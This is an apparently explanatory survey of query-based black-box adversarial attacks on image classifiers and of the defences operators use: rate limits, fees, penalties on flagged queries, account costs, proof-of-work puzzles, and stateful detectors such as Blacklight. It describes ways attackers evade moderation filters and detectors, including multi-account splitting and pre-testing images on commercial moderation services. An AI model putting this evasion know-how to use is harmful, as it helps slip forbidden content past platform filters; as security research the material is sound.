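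The RayS attack (Chen, 2020) does not use gradients. When the limit applies to each brightness value separately, successful perturbations usually change nearly every value by the full amount allowed, either up or down, so RayS treats a direction as a list of plus and minus signs. The attacker starts with all pluses and measures the distance to the boundary by bisection, then flips the signs in one half of the picture, then the other half, then each quarter, and so on in smaller blocks. After each flip, the attacker makes one query at the current best distance to check whether the new direction is an improvement, and uses more queries for a new bisection only if it is.

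*ADBA* (2024) cuts down even on those bisections. The attacker tries two candidate flips at the same distance. If only one gets a wrong label, that one is better, and the attacker doesn't need to locate either boundary exactly. If both get a wrong label, the attacker reduces the distance until only one does.

### How the query counts fell

Debenedetti and colleagues ran several of these attacks on ResNet-50 and counted the queries each needed to bring the median perturbation down to a set size. They measured size with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. ℓ∞, the measure used for the digits, is the largest change to any one brightness value. ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

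| Target size | Attack | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance of 10 | OPT | 9,731 |
| ℓ2 distance of 10 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 |
| ℓ2 distance of 10 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 |
| ℓ2 distance of 10 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 |
| ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 | HopSkipJump | 3,591 |
| ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 | RayS | 328 |

For ℓ2, HopSkipJump needed less than a fifth of OPT's queries. For ℓ∞, RayS needed about a eleventh of HopSkipJump's. (At least half of every attack's queries got the label that the attacker was trying to avoid, which can cost more than the total suggests.)

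The ℓ∞ target for RayS and the ℓ2 target for HopSkipJump allow different changes to an image, so the table doesn't show that RayS is five times as efficient as HopSkipJump was for ℓ2. An attacker could change 100 of the 150,528 brightness values from black to full brightness and stay within an ℓ2 distance of 10, but each of those changes is about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit. Changing every value by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ2 distance of about 12. On the same network, HopSkipJump needed twice as many queries for the ℓ∞ target as for the ℓ2 one.

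An attack's query count depends as much on the stopping point as on the measure. The Boundary Attack took 1.2 million queries when Brendel and colleagues let it run to the end, but 4,555 when Debenedetti's group stopped at a distance of 10. The ranking of attacks can also change. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes OPT as an improvement on the Boundary Attack, yet in the table OPT needs more than twice as many queries. The same paper reports that researchers later turned to attacks based on the geometry of the boundary because estimating gradients took many queries. One of these, SurFree, tries random directions and uses the boundary's expected shape to decide how to follow each one, without estimating gradients.

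Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give more recent counts in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. They attacked ResNet-50 using 200 photographs and a looser ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 (nearly 13/255). Their own attack is called DPAttack.

| Attack | Success within 50 queries | Success within 5,000 queries | Median queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 21.0% | 149 |
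| RayS | 16.5% | 100% | 263 |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 100% | 102 |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 100% | 39 |

The medians in the last column are for attacks allowed up to 5,000 queries, and they leave out failures. This makes HopSkipJump look faster than RayS, because it succeeded on only the easiest fifth of the photographs. Its low success rate is also hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, where it reached a stricter limit on about half the photographs in 3,591 queries. Debenedetti and colleagues had adopted some improved settings from other researchers, which may explain the difference. The figures for RayS agree better, since a looser limit should reduce the earlier 328 queries somewhat.

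DPAttack's main advantage is its first guess. RayS starts by brightening every value equally, and on average must brighten them by 0.518, about half the full range, before the label changes. Liu and colleagues instead split the photograph into small blocks and measure how strongly coarse and fine patterns vary from block to block. They generate random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns and use its signs as the starting direction. Choosing this direction takes no queries, and it reaches the boundary at 0.078 on average. When they later flip signs, they flip whole runs of equal signs together to avoid breaking up the starting pattern.

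A version of the attack with a preset block size fooled the network on 20.5% of the photographs within five queries, which are too few to learn much from the network's answers. The starting pattern, like the stripes in Square Attack, exploits what researchers already know about image networks in general. Some of the recent fall in query counts comes from this knowledge rather than from better use of the answers.

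Hiding a classifier's scores now protects it much less than it once did. On ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 0.05, Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries using scores. Using only labels, RayS needed about 24 times as many queries as Square Attack, while the later DPAttack needed three or four times as many. The comparison is rough because the results do not all come from the same sample of photographs, and the trained copies of the network may also have differed.

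Adversarial training still offers some protection. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% of photographs against the ordinary ResNet-50, but on about half against an adversarially trained ImageNet model.

Query counts from a laboratory network may also be too low for a real service. Attack programs often send brightness values too fine for an ordinary image file to store. Debenedetti and colleagues used only values that a file can store when they ran RayS against a commercial detector of sexual images. The attack needed 225 queries to reach a median change of 32/255, which is noticeable but left the content recognizable. Liu's group had more success with four commercial labelling services, run by Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. With changes limited to 0.05, they changed the label for 75% to 100% of the photographs, and the median on every service was between 21 and 23 queries.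 The tasks differ, however, because a general labelling service has many possible wrong labels and a detector has only one.

### Why the queries resemble one another

Apart from a good first guess, these methods all depend on comparing the classifier's answers to nearly identical pictures. In NES, the noise has a typical size of 0.001 of the brightness range, about a quarter of one step in an ordinary image file. If an attacker added this noise to such a file and saved the result in the same format, rounding would erase it in about 95% of the values. A real attack through image files needs coarser noise, but the 50 copies would still look the same to a person.

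In Square Attack, each query differs from the best picture so far only inside one square. That square covers 2.5% of the picture after the first ten queries and about 0.3% after a thousand. HopSkipJump draws all B pictures in a batch from a small neighbourhood of one boundary point. Bisection also produces queries that are close together. The last two of ten blends differ by about a thousandth of the distance between the two starting pictures, which is less than one brightness step in any pixel.

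The attacker can't easily avoid sending similar queries. A difference between two scores shows the effect of a change only if the rest of the picture stays the same, and a boundary is roughly flat only over short distances. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off for an attacker who disguises queries by rotating them, shifting them or adding noise. Stronger disguises make the queries less alike but make the answers less useful for the search.

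An attack that searches from one picture sends the classifier many near-copies of it, whereas a universal pattern can be added to unrelated photographs. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that a service could treat a large number of similar queries in a short time as fraud, and they gave this as a reason to design attacks that need fewer queries. Their own attack, HopSkipJump, still sends hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures.

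## Limiting and pricing queries

An operator who limits queries or charges for them can stop a long search without recognizing it as an attack. Some operators have done neither. Eykholt and colleagues describe two fraudsters who used a modified phone in 2018 to feed deepfaked faces straight into a Chinese face recognition app, and then issued fake tax invoices through a shell company. The app apparently let them try as often as they liked.

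A user's access budget is the number or cost of queries that the operator allows them. The renewal budget, or Q_max, is the total number of queries from all users after which the operator replaces the deployed models. If 1,000 users each have an access budget of 500 queries a day, they can send 500,000 a day in total. If they did, an operator with a renewal budget of 100,000 would replace the models five times a day, even though no user had exceeded their access budget.

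### Rate limits and fees

Commercial services publish very different limits. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, allows free users 4 requests a minute and 500 a day, according to its *Public vs Premium API*. Google Cloud allows each customer project 1,800 requests a minute to its image-labelling service. AWS's default limit for some common operations in Rekognition, its image service, is 5 or 50 requests a second, depending on the region. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists limits for its moderation service: 5 requests a second on the free tier and 1,000 every ten seconds on the standard tier.

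The table shows how long three attacks on ResNet-50 and Inception v3 would take at these rates if nothing else slowed them down. The first row is only an illustration, since VirusTotal scans files and these attacks alter images.

| Limit | RayS (328 queries) | HopSkipJump (3,591 queries) | Label-only NES (2.7 million queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, free | 82 minutes | just over 7 days | 15 years |
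| AWS, slower regions | 66 seconds | 12 minutes | 6 days |
| Google Cloud | 11 seconds | 2 minutes | 25 hours |
| Microsoft, standard | 3 seconds | 36 seconds | 7.5 hours |

A limit as strict as VirusTotal's would have ruled out the early label-only attacks, but an attack using RayS would still take less than an hour and a half under it. The other limits barely hinder any recent attack. Their purpose, as Google Cloud explains, is to share the service fairly and prevent overloading. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all consider requests for higher limits.

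Strict limits burden honest users who have many files to check. At VirusTotal's free rate, checking 5,000 files would take ten days. Once a user reaches the quota, the service refuses further requests. Daily quotas reset at midnight UTC, according to VirusTotal's *How consumption quotas are handled*. The company sells a faster tier, and VirusTotal's *How can I have access to a higher quota?* offers to consider extra quota for projects that contribute samples, such as honeypots (decoy computers that collect malware). An operator can therefore keep a low default without shutting out useful heavy users, but has to review their requests for more quota.

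Fees deter attackers even less. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed the first 1,000 image analyses each month as free and the next ones at $1.50 per thousand. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition* lists $1 per thousand images for the first million in a month and 80 cents per thousand after that. RayS's 328 queries would cost nothing at Google and 33 cents at Amazon. HopSkipJump would cost less than $4 at either, and 2.7 million queries would cost about $4,000 at Google or $2,400 at Amazon.

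If an error is worth $100 to the attacker, the operator would have to charge 30 cents per query to make 328 queries cost that much. That is about 200 times Google's price. An honest customer with a million images would then pay about $305,000 instead of $1,500. A flat fee falls mainly on honest customers because they send most of the queries, so charging extra for queries they rarely send makes more sense.

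### Charging more for flagged queries

On a social network, the obvious candidates are flagged queries, which the classifier labels as forbidden. The definition depends only on the classifier's answer. A picture of a puppy counts as flagged if the classifier mistakes it for pornography, and a pornographic picture that gets through does not. Debenedetti and colleagues express the attacker's total cost as

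cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, including flagged ones, and c₀ is the base cost of each, such as a fee or waiting time. Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each, such as a share of the price of a suspended account.

Suppose a query costs a tenth of a cent, a new account costs $7, and the platform blocks an account at its seventh flagged upload. Each flagged query then costs an extra $1. In the ResNet-50 experiment with a limit of 8/255 on each brightness value, HopSkipJump made 3,591 queries, of which 1,789 were flagged. RayS made 328, with 244 flagged. (The photographs were not forbidden material, so the group counted a query as flagged if the picture kept the label that the attacker was trying to avoid.)

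HopSkipJump: 3,591 × $0.001 + 1,789 × $1 = $1,792.59

RayS: 328 × $0.001 + 244 × $1 = $244.33

Without the penalty, the same attacks would cost $3.59 and 33 cents. The penalty makes RayS more than 700 times as expensive but adds nothing to the costs of an honest user whose uploads all pass. Keeping the base cost at a tenth of a cent and varying the penalty gives these totals:

| Extra cost of a flagged query | HopSkipJump | RayS | HopSkipJump's cost relative to RayS |
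|---|---|---|---|
| none | $3.59 | $0.33 | 10.9 times |
| $0.001 | $5.38 | $0.57 | 9.4 times |
| $0.01 | $21.48 | $2.77 | 7.8 times |
| $0.10 | $182.49 | $24.73 | 7.4 times |
| $1.00 | $1,792.59 | $244.33 | 7.3 times |

RayS is always cheaper than HopSkipJump because it makes fewer queries, both flagged and unflagged. Its relative advantage shrinks as the penalty for flagged queries rises, because 74% of its queries are flagged, compared with 50% of HopSkipJump's.

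To estimate how many unflagged queries an attacker could realistically make for each flagged one, Debenedetti's group looked at platform rules as of October 2023. Meta stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but it let users put 1,000 photos in one album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the group guessed meant five to ten. They concluded that an attacker with a single account could make at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones. They admit this is an educated guess, because platforms reveal little about their filters.

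Penalties also hurt honest users when the classifier is wrong. If it flags 1% of innocent photos, someone who uploads 1,000 of them can expect ten violations, enough for a 30-day restriction under those rules unless a person reviews the decisions. The platform therefore needs a low false alarm rate before it can punish people automatically.

A company that sells classification can't easily impose such penalties, because its customers send forbidden images precisely to have them detected. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of sexual images that charged the same for every query. Attackers may be able to use such services to get around a platform's own rules. Microsoft suggests its moderation service for businesses such as online marketplaces, gaming companies and messaging platforms. An attacker who knew which service a platform used could open a developer account with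 that service, alter the picture until it passed, and upload only the finished version to the platform. The picture might still be blocked if the platform used stricter settings or additional filters.

### Trading flagged queries for unflagged ones

An attacker who pays mainly for flagged queries has reason to use a search that triggers fewer flags, even if it takes more queries. Bisection takes about ten queries to find a boundary to within a thousandth of an interval, and about five of them will be flagged. Moving towards the boundary from the unflagged side in steps of a thousandth of the interval takes about 500 queries on average, but only the last is flagged. By the cost formula, the slower search is cheaper when the penalty is more than about 120 times the base cost.

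Debenedetti's group changed existing attacks along these lines and reduced their flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Against the commercial detector, the change to RayS cut flagged queries from 172 to 79, while total queries rose only from 225 to 311. If a platform blocked accounts after seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. By the formula, the changed version costs less once the penalty exceeds about 0.9 times the base cost, so almost any penalty makes the change worthwhile.

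Attacks that minimize the ℓ2 distance needed a far larger increase in queries to reduce the number flagged, making 350 to 1,420 times as many in total. For HopSkipJump, flagged queries fell from 953 to about 610, but unflagged ones rose from about 800 to more than 1.1 million. The attacker gains from this trade only if the penalty for a flagged query is more than about 3,300 times the base cost of a query. That threshold lies within the group's estimated range of 1,000 to 10,000, so it is unclear whether a real attacker would gain anything.

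*Rewriting the Budget* points out that a million unflagged queries can cost more than the flagged ones they replace. If X suspends an account after ten violations, 100 flagged queries use up ten accounts. With a daily limit of 2,400 posts per account, an attacker who opened a new account each time they reached the limit would need about 400 accounts to make a million unflagged posts.

The paper's own attacks take into account the ratio of the price of a flagged query to that of an unflagged one from the start. The attacker tests a point nearer the unflagged end of the interval, rather than the midpoint as in bisection, and moves it closer to that end as the ratio rises. At a ratio of 1,000, bisection costs about 2.5 times as much as this search. The attacks also shift the queries they use to estimate gradients towards the unflagged side and give the rarer flagged answers more weight. The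 gains were small at ratios of two and five, but at 100 and 1,000 the new gradient estimates alone reduced the size of the perturbation by about 40% for the same total cost. The changed attacks also did better than the earlier low-flag version of HopSkipJump when unflagged queries were free.

Raising penalties alone therefore encourages attackers to send more unflagged queries, so a platform also needs to limit ordinary uploads. But the modified version of RayS made only 232 unflagged queries, which many such limits would allow. The penalty for its 79 flagged queries depends on the price of a new account.

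### Multiple accounts

*Rigged votes* in online rankings raise the same problem. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), which deals with the chatbot ranking Chatbot Arena, divides the recurring cost of an attack into

⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action

where N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the number one account can perform, c_account is the price of an account and c_action is the price of an action. The brackets mean rounding up. If N is the number of flagged queries and m is seven, the original RayS attack on ResNet-50 needs 35 accounts and HopSkipJump needs 256.

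An attacker with several accounts can get around any limit applied to each account separately. Google Cloud sets its quotas per project, so use in one project does not reduce the allowance in another. VirusTotal forbids users to register several accounts to get around its limits, but it can enforce this only if it can tell which accounts belong to the same user. Eykholt and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each account sends a single query, so no account has a suspicious history. A renewal budget avoids this weakness because it counts all users' queries together.

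*Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* reports that attackers can buy accounts cheaply, and that CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated programs), rate limits and device checks raise the price without stopping a determined buyer. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) reports that when researchers created test accounts, Google required a phone number for each one and accepted the same number for only two accounts, even if the user later removed it. Facebook immediately blocked additional accounts created in quick succession. Under a rule like Google's, 35 accounts would require 18 phone numbers and 256 would require 128.

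A phone number is a good requirement because most honest users already have one, whereas an attacker has to keep finding more. (It does exclude people without a phone and deter those who need to stay anonymous.) Payment details work similarly. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that someone who rotates between accounts may need new payment and verification methods, and that the rotation can look unusual to the platform.

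*Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a stronger limit. People would receive a digital credential proving that they are real without revealing who they are, and a service could use it to limit how many accounts each person opens. Suspended users could then not keep returning under new names. The paper acknowledges that websites must weigh the abuse they prevent against the legitimate users they might lose. An attacker might pay other people for the use of their credentials, though recruiting 35 people is harder than buying 35 accounts.

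### Withholding scores

An operator can also lengthen a search by returning only a label. The extra queries matter more on a platform that punishes flagged ones. A score-based attack usually starts from the forbidden picture, so nearly every query before the first success is flagged, but there may be very few of them. Square Attack's median of 11 queries would mean about ten flagged ones, or two accounts at seven violations each, compared with 35 accounts for RayS. (RayS had a stricter limit on the perturbation, which exaggerates the gap.)

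Many services return something between a label and an exact score. The commercial detector that Debenedetti's group attacked rated each image from 1 to 5. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, its older moderation service gave a yes-or-no classification for each type of content, while the newer one has several severity levels. The levels let customers set different thresholds for a children's game and a forum for adults, but they also give an attacker more information. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that many providers of language models have instead restricted access to log-probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next words, because outsiders could use them to copy the model.

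### Charging in computation

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, object that shortened or distorted answers make a service worse for honest users. They would rather give full answers and make users pay with computing time. Their target is model extraction, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on its answers, but the method could apply to other long series of queries. It has four steps:

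1. A user sends a batch of queries. The server estimates how much the answers would reveal about the model's training data by having 50 or 250 auxiliary models vote on each label. The more they disagree, the more the answer is assumed to reveal.
2. The server adds this estimate to the user's running total and compares the total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries.
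3. It sends the user a puzzle. The time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the gap between the two totals.
4. The user's computer solves the puzzle, and the server checks the solution and releases the answers.

The puzzle is HashCash, which Bitcoin mining also uses. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns text into seemingly random bits. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer has to find an ending for it that makes the hash of the whole string start with k zeros. Each attempt has a 1 in 2^k chance of success, so a solution takes 2^k attempts on average, and each additional zero doubles that number. The server can check a solution by computing one hash.

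On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the puzzles increased an ordinary user's time for 10,000 queries from 74 to 84 seconds. An attacker who tried to copy the model using unrelated photographs needed 21,283 seconds, almost 300 times as long as without the puzzles. But an attacker with suitable pictures looked just like an ordinary user. On CIFAR-10, one such attacker made a copy with 91.7% accuracy from 8,000 queries, and the puzzles increased the time only from 132 to 163 seconds.

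Dziedzic and colleagues did not test attacks that search for adversarial examples. The closest attack they tried was an extraction attack that made small changes to 150 starting pictures. On MNIST, the attack took 91 seconds, hardly longer than ordinary use. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the puzzles made it take nearly eight times as long. The system therefore sometimes requires more work for slightly altered copies, but not reliably.

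A search for one adversarial example is also short. Even at about two seconds per query, the average for the attacker with unrelated photographs, 328 queries would take less than 12 minutes. To stop such an attack, puzzles would have to take much longer from the first few queries, when the server has little evidence that the user is an attacker.

Attackers can also weaken this defence by splitting their queries across multiple accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that the attacker still has to solve the puzzles for every account, but splitting reduces the total time because puzzle time grows exponentially with the gap. If one account's gap leads to a 10,000-second puzzle, two accounts with half the gap each would face puzzles of about 100 seconds, or 200 seconds in total. They suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately to remove this advantage, but leave that version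 for future work. Puzzles also use electricity and take longer on slow computers, so an honest user with an old machine may wait longer than an attacker with a fast one.

### Prepared attacks and known errors

A query budget doesn't limit attackers who practise offline on a bought or leaked copy of the classifier, or on a similar public model. A strict budget can help against attackers who train a substitute on the target's answers, because they need queries to collect those answers. Dziedzic and colleagues list extraction attacks on small images that need fewer than 10,000 queries if the attacker has suitable pictures, and 2 million to 20 million if the attacker has only synthetic ones. At 500 queries a day, 8,000 queries would take 16 days and 2 million would take 11 years. Debenedetti and colleagues add that the attacker needs examples of flagged inputs to train a substitute, so penalties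 for flagged queries apply as well.

An attacker who guesses well, with little or no searching, may never come close to a query limit. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of a phishing-page detector in use, which found a few inputs designed to evade it. The attackers had used blurring, cropping and misspelling rather than any published attack algorithm.

Once an attacker finds an input that passes, they can resubmit it without incurring the penalties for flagged queries. Suppose a filter misses 2% of forbidden pictures and allows each account 500 uploads a day. An attacker who sends different forbidden pictures will have about 49 flagged before one passes, which uses up seven accounts if each is closed after seven violations. A single account can then upload that picture 500 times a day at the base price. Anyone else who receives the picture can do the same without repeating the search, until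 the operator recognizes the picture or changes the classifier.

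## Detecting attacks by remembering past queries

Goodfellow suggested a simple remedy for repeated attacks, the memorisation defence. The service stores every input it receives and declines to answer any input it has already stored. He meant it only as a toy example, but it blocks exact repeats of an earlier query, which no fixed classifier can do.

With 10,000 queries to the earlier CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a 2% error rate, the test set attack produces 9,951 errors on average if there is no store of past queries. With the store, an attacker who keeps resending the first mislabelled picture gets only refusals, so the total stays at one error. An attacker who sends a new picture every time gets about 200 errors, the same as honest users would. In both cases, the expected error rate is at most 2%.

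A service that has to return a label can answer each repeated query with a random one. If there are ten labels, an attacker who wants a particular one then gets it a tenth of the time. This is little use to a spam filter, which has only two labels and would let half of the repeats through. Goodfellow suggests that a spam filter could instead mark as spam every message it would otherwise refuse to classify.

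Refusing repeated queries can block email from honest senders. When a company sends the same newsletter to two customers, both customers' mail programs may submit it to the server for a spam check. The server answers the first query and refuses the second, so only one customer receives the newsletter. Tests on standard image collections don't reveal this problem because their images rarely repeat.

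Attackers can also get around exact matching. Someone with a private copy of the classifier can find 10,000 different inputs that it misclassifies offline and send each one once, for an error rate of 100%. An attacker without a copy can change one pixel of a picture by one brightness step so that it no longer matches. Goodfellow expected defenders to respond by rejecting approximate matches too. Rejecting them would also catch many attackers who are still searching for errors, since a search from one picture produces many near-copies of it.

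### The parts of a stateful detector

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe the parts that stateful detectors have in common:

- A feature extractor turns each query into a description, usually a short one, that should change little when the picture changes little.
- A query store holds the descriptions of earlier queries.
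- A similarity measure gives the distance between two descriptions.
- A threshold sets how close a new query must be to earlier ones to count as suspicious.
- An action follows, such as refusing the query or closing the account.

The memorisation defence uses the input itself as the description, counts only a distance of zero as a match, and refuses any query that matches.

### Fifty neighbours

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built what they believed was the first detector to use past queries to identify searches for adversarial examples. It keeps a separate query history for each account.

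Comparing raw pixels would be easy to evade, because shifting a picture slightly can change most of its pixel values. It would also mean keeping every user's pictures. The group therefore trained a small neural network, the encoder, to turn each picture into 256 numbers. They trained it on two kinds of pairs: a picture with an altered copy of itself, such as a rotated or brightened one, and two different pictures. Training minimized

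‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of a picture and its altered copy, and e₃ and e₄ are the encodings of two different pictures. The first term shrinks as e₁ and e₂ move closer together. The second shrinks as e₃ and e₄ move apart and reaches zero when they are m apart, so training doesn't push them any further.

When a query arrives, the detector finds the 50 nearest encodings in that account's store and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below the threshold, the operator closes the account and clears its store. Averaging over more neighbours allowed a higher threshold without more false alarms, which forces attackers to spread their queries more widely. But the gain levelled off at around 50, and using more neighbours delays detection, because the detector can't react until it has stored that many queries.

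The detector's threshold is set so that it would flag 0.1% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, or 50, if they all arrived in random order. An account that had sent fewer but equally varied pictures should cause fewer false alarms, because each picture's nearest neighbours would tend to be further away.

The group then ran two label-only attacks, each meant to produce a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any brightness value by more than 0.05. After each detection, the attack continued as if the attacker had opened a new account.

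| Attack | Average queries | Detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51.0 |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 | 51.1 |

Both attacks set off one detection for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible. The detector needs 50 stored queries to calculate an average, so the 51st is the first it can flag. After each detection, it clears the store and has to collect another 50. NES set off 22 times as many detections as the Boundary Attack because it made 22 times as many queries, not because it was easier to recognize.

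This detector therefore offers much less protection against shorter attacks. An attack of 328 queries, the median for RayS on ResNet-50, would be detected at most six times. If a new account costs $7, as in the earlier example, the attacker would lose at most $42, compared with about $2,000 for the Boundary Attack.

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who disguise their queries. Simple disguises, such as changing the brightness, didn't help, as the detector still flagged about one query in 51. A disguise from a specially trained network reduced this to one in 138. That attack succeeded for 76% of pictures, with an average of 97 detections per success. A simpler detector that compared raw pixels caught it only 12 times, which justifies the added complexity of the encoder.

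An attacker with only one account has to wait for the stored queries to expire after each detection. If the operator keeps them for 100 hours, 97 detections add up to a delay of 9,700 hours, or more than a year. The 328-query attack, with six detections, would be delayed by 25 days.

The detector does little to stop an attacker who will accept any error. The group's classifier was 92% accurate, so such an attacker would need to try about 13 ordinary pictures to find one it got wrong. If the attacker then used an account to send only copies of that picture, the account would get 50 answers before the detector could react, whereas the memorisation defence would refuse the second copy.

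The detector also can't recognize an adversarial example prepared on another model. The group proposed combining the detector with adversarial training that uses examples made on several models. This reduced the success rate of one simple prepared attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but it raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. At that rate, someone looking for any error would need to try only about seven ordinary pictures.

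### Fingerprints shared by all accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector designed to catch attackers who can easily replace a closed account. It keeps one store of past queries for all users and refuses any query that closely matches an earlier one, whoever sent it. The comparison has to be fast, because the store may hold millions of queries. Comparing one ImageNet photograph with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes on the group's server.

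Blacklight instead reduces each picture to a fingerprint of 50 hashes, the seemingly random strings of bits that also appear in the computing puzzles described earlier:

1. Sort every brightness value into a bin 50 steps wide on the 0-to-255 scale.
2. Put the binned values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for ImageNet). A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
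3. Hash each run together with a secret random string.
4. Keep the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order.
5. Look up these hashes in the store. If a single earlier fingerprint shares more than 25 of them, refuse the query.

The bins hide most small perturbations because similar brightness values, such as 120 and 123, fall into the same bin. A change that moves one value into another bin affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs. Because hashes are practically random, there is a 72% chance that none of the 50 kept hashes came from those runs. Near-copies therefore have nearly the same fingerprint, while unrelated pictures share few hashes or none. The secret string prevents attackers from calculating fingerprints themselves.

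Li's group tested five attacks on four classifiers, for tasks ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Blacklight usually detected an attack after two to six queries, though the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected every query that matched an earlier one, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. Even without a defence, though, fewer than half of the label-only NES attacks on ImageNet succeeded within that limit.

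On CIFAR-10, the group compared Blacklight with the 50-neighbour detector. Attackers could continue after each detection, and the defence refused only the queries it had flagged.

| Attack | Queries flagged, 50-neighbour detector | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attack success, 50-neighbour detector | Attack success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES with labels | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
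| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The comparison puts the older detector at a disadvantage because it can never flag more than one query in 51, or about 2%. That defence relied on closing accounts, and its original measure of success was how many accounts the attacker lost. But if accounts are cheap, the table better indicates what an operator can expect.

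Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to eight attacks in a later version of *Blacklight* and found that detection usually took two to nine queries. They also considered putting all users' queries into one store for the 50-neighbour detector. With a million small pictures in the store, checking a new query took about 240 times as long as classifying it. Blacklight's lookup time, by contrast, hardly depends on the size of the store.

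Blacklight still has to clear its store from time to time, perhaps once a day. An attacker could stop after each refusal and resume once the store is empty. According to the 2020 paper, HopSkipJump would need 1,092 of these pauses on CIFAR-10, or about three years with daily clearing. The attack made 1,125 queries in total, so it would average about one useful query a day. At that rate, a 39-query attack, the median for DPAttack on ResNet-50, would take less than six weeks.

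Very short attacks also give the detector fewer queries to compare. To imitate more efficient attacks, Li's group kept only ten evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight detected at least 91% of the shortened sequences from HopSkipJump and score-based NES, but only 48% of those from the Boundary Attack and 31% of those from label-only NES.

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) replaced the fingerprint with a perceptual hash, which should stay similar for pictures that look alike, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if its input changes at all. PIHA blurs the picture slightly, keeps only the hue, adds up the values in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, and records how neighbouring values compare. According to Pusan National University, small perturbations and colour changes do not affect the result. In tests by Hooda and colleagues, PIHA detected more attack queries than Blacklight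 on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. It was so slow on ImageNet that they checked 100,000 pictures for false alarms and extrapolated, instead of the million they checked elsewhere.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Every stateful detector needs a threshold for how similar queries must be before it flags them, and no threshold is perfectly safe. Attackers can evade a detector that flags only very close matches by spreading their queries a little more widely, but loosening the threshold makes the detector refuse honest users whose pictures happen to be similar.

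Hooda and colleagues proved a limit on how well a detector can do both jobs. The idea is easiest to see when each picture is a single number. Suppose honest inputs cluster around whole numbers, and the detector rounds each input to the nearest whole number. A false alarm occurs when an honest input strays so far from its cluster that it rounds to the wrong number. The attacker takes an honest input and adds random bell-curve noise. The detector catches the new query only if it rounds to the same number as the original, so

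detection rate ≤ 1 − P(|noise| > 0.5) × (1 − false alarm rate)

An input exactly at a whole number needs noise of more than 0.5 to escape. Any other starting point makes escape more likely, which is why the formula gives an upper limit. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the limits are:

| Typical size of the noise | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 1 | 38% |

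Accepting false alarms on 5% of inputs from honest users would raise the middle figure only from 68% to 70%. In this simple model, the attacker's choice of noise matters far more than the false-alarm rate the operator accepts.

The general result covers other feature extractors and inputs with many dimensions:

detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − false alarm rate))

Here δ is the attacker's noise and M is the average distance between honest pictures. K_U and K_L are the largest and smallest factors by which the feature extractor can stretch a distance. To keep false alarms rare, the operator must set the threshold below the distance between most honest pictures. Enough noise will then move a query past the threshold.

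The limit is too loose to matter much for the usual attacks. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs. Noise that small is almost always below the limit in the formula, so the formula allows a detection rate near 100%. The theorem rules out reliable detection only when the attacker's noise is comparable to the differences between honest pictures.

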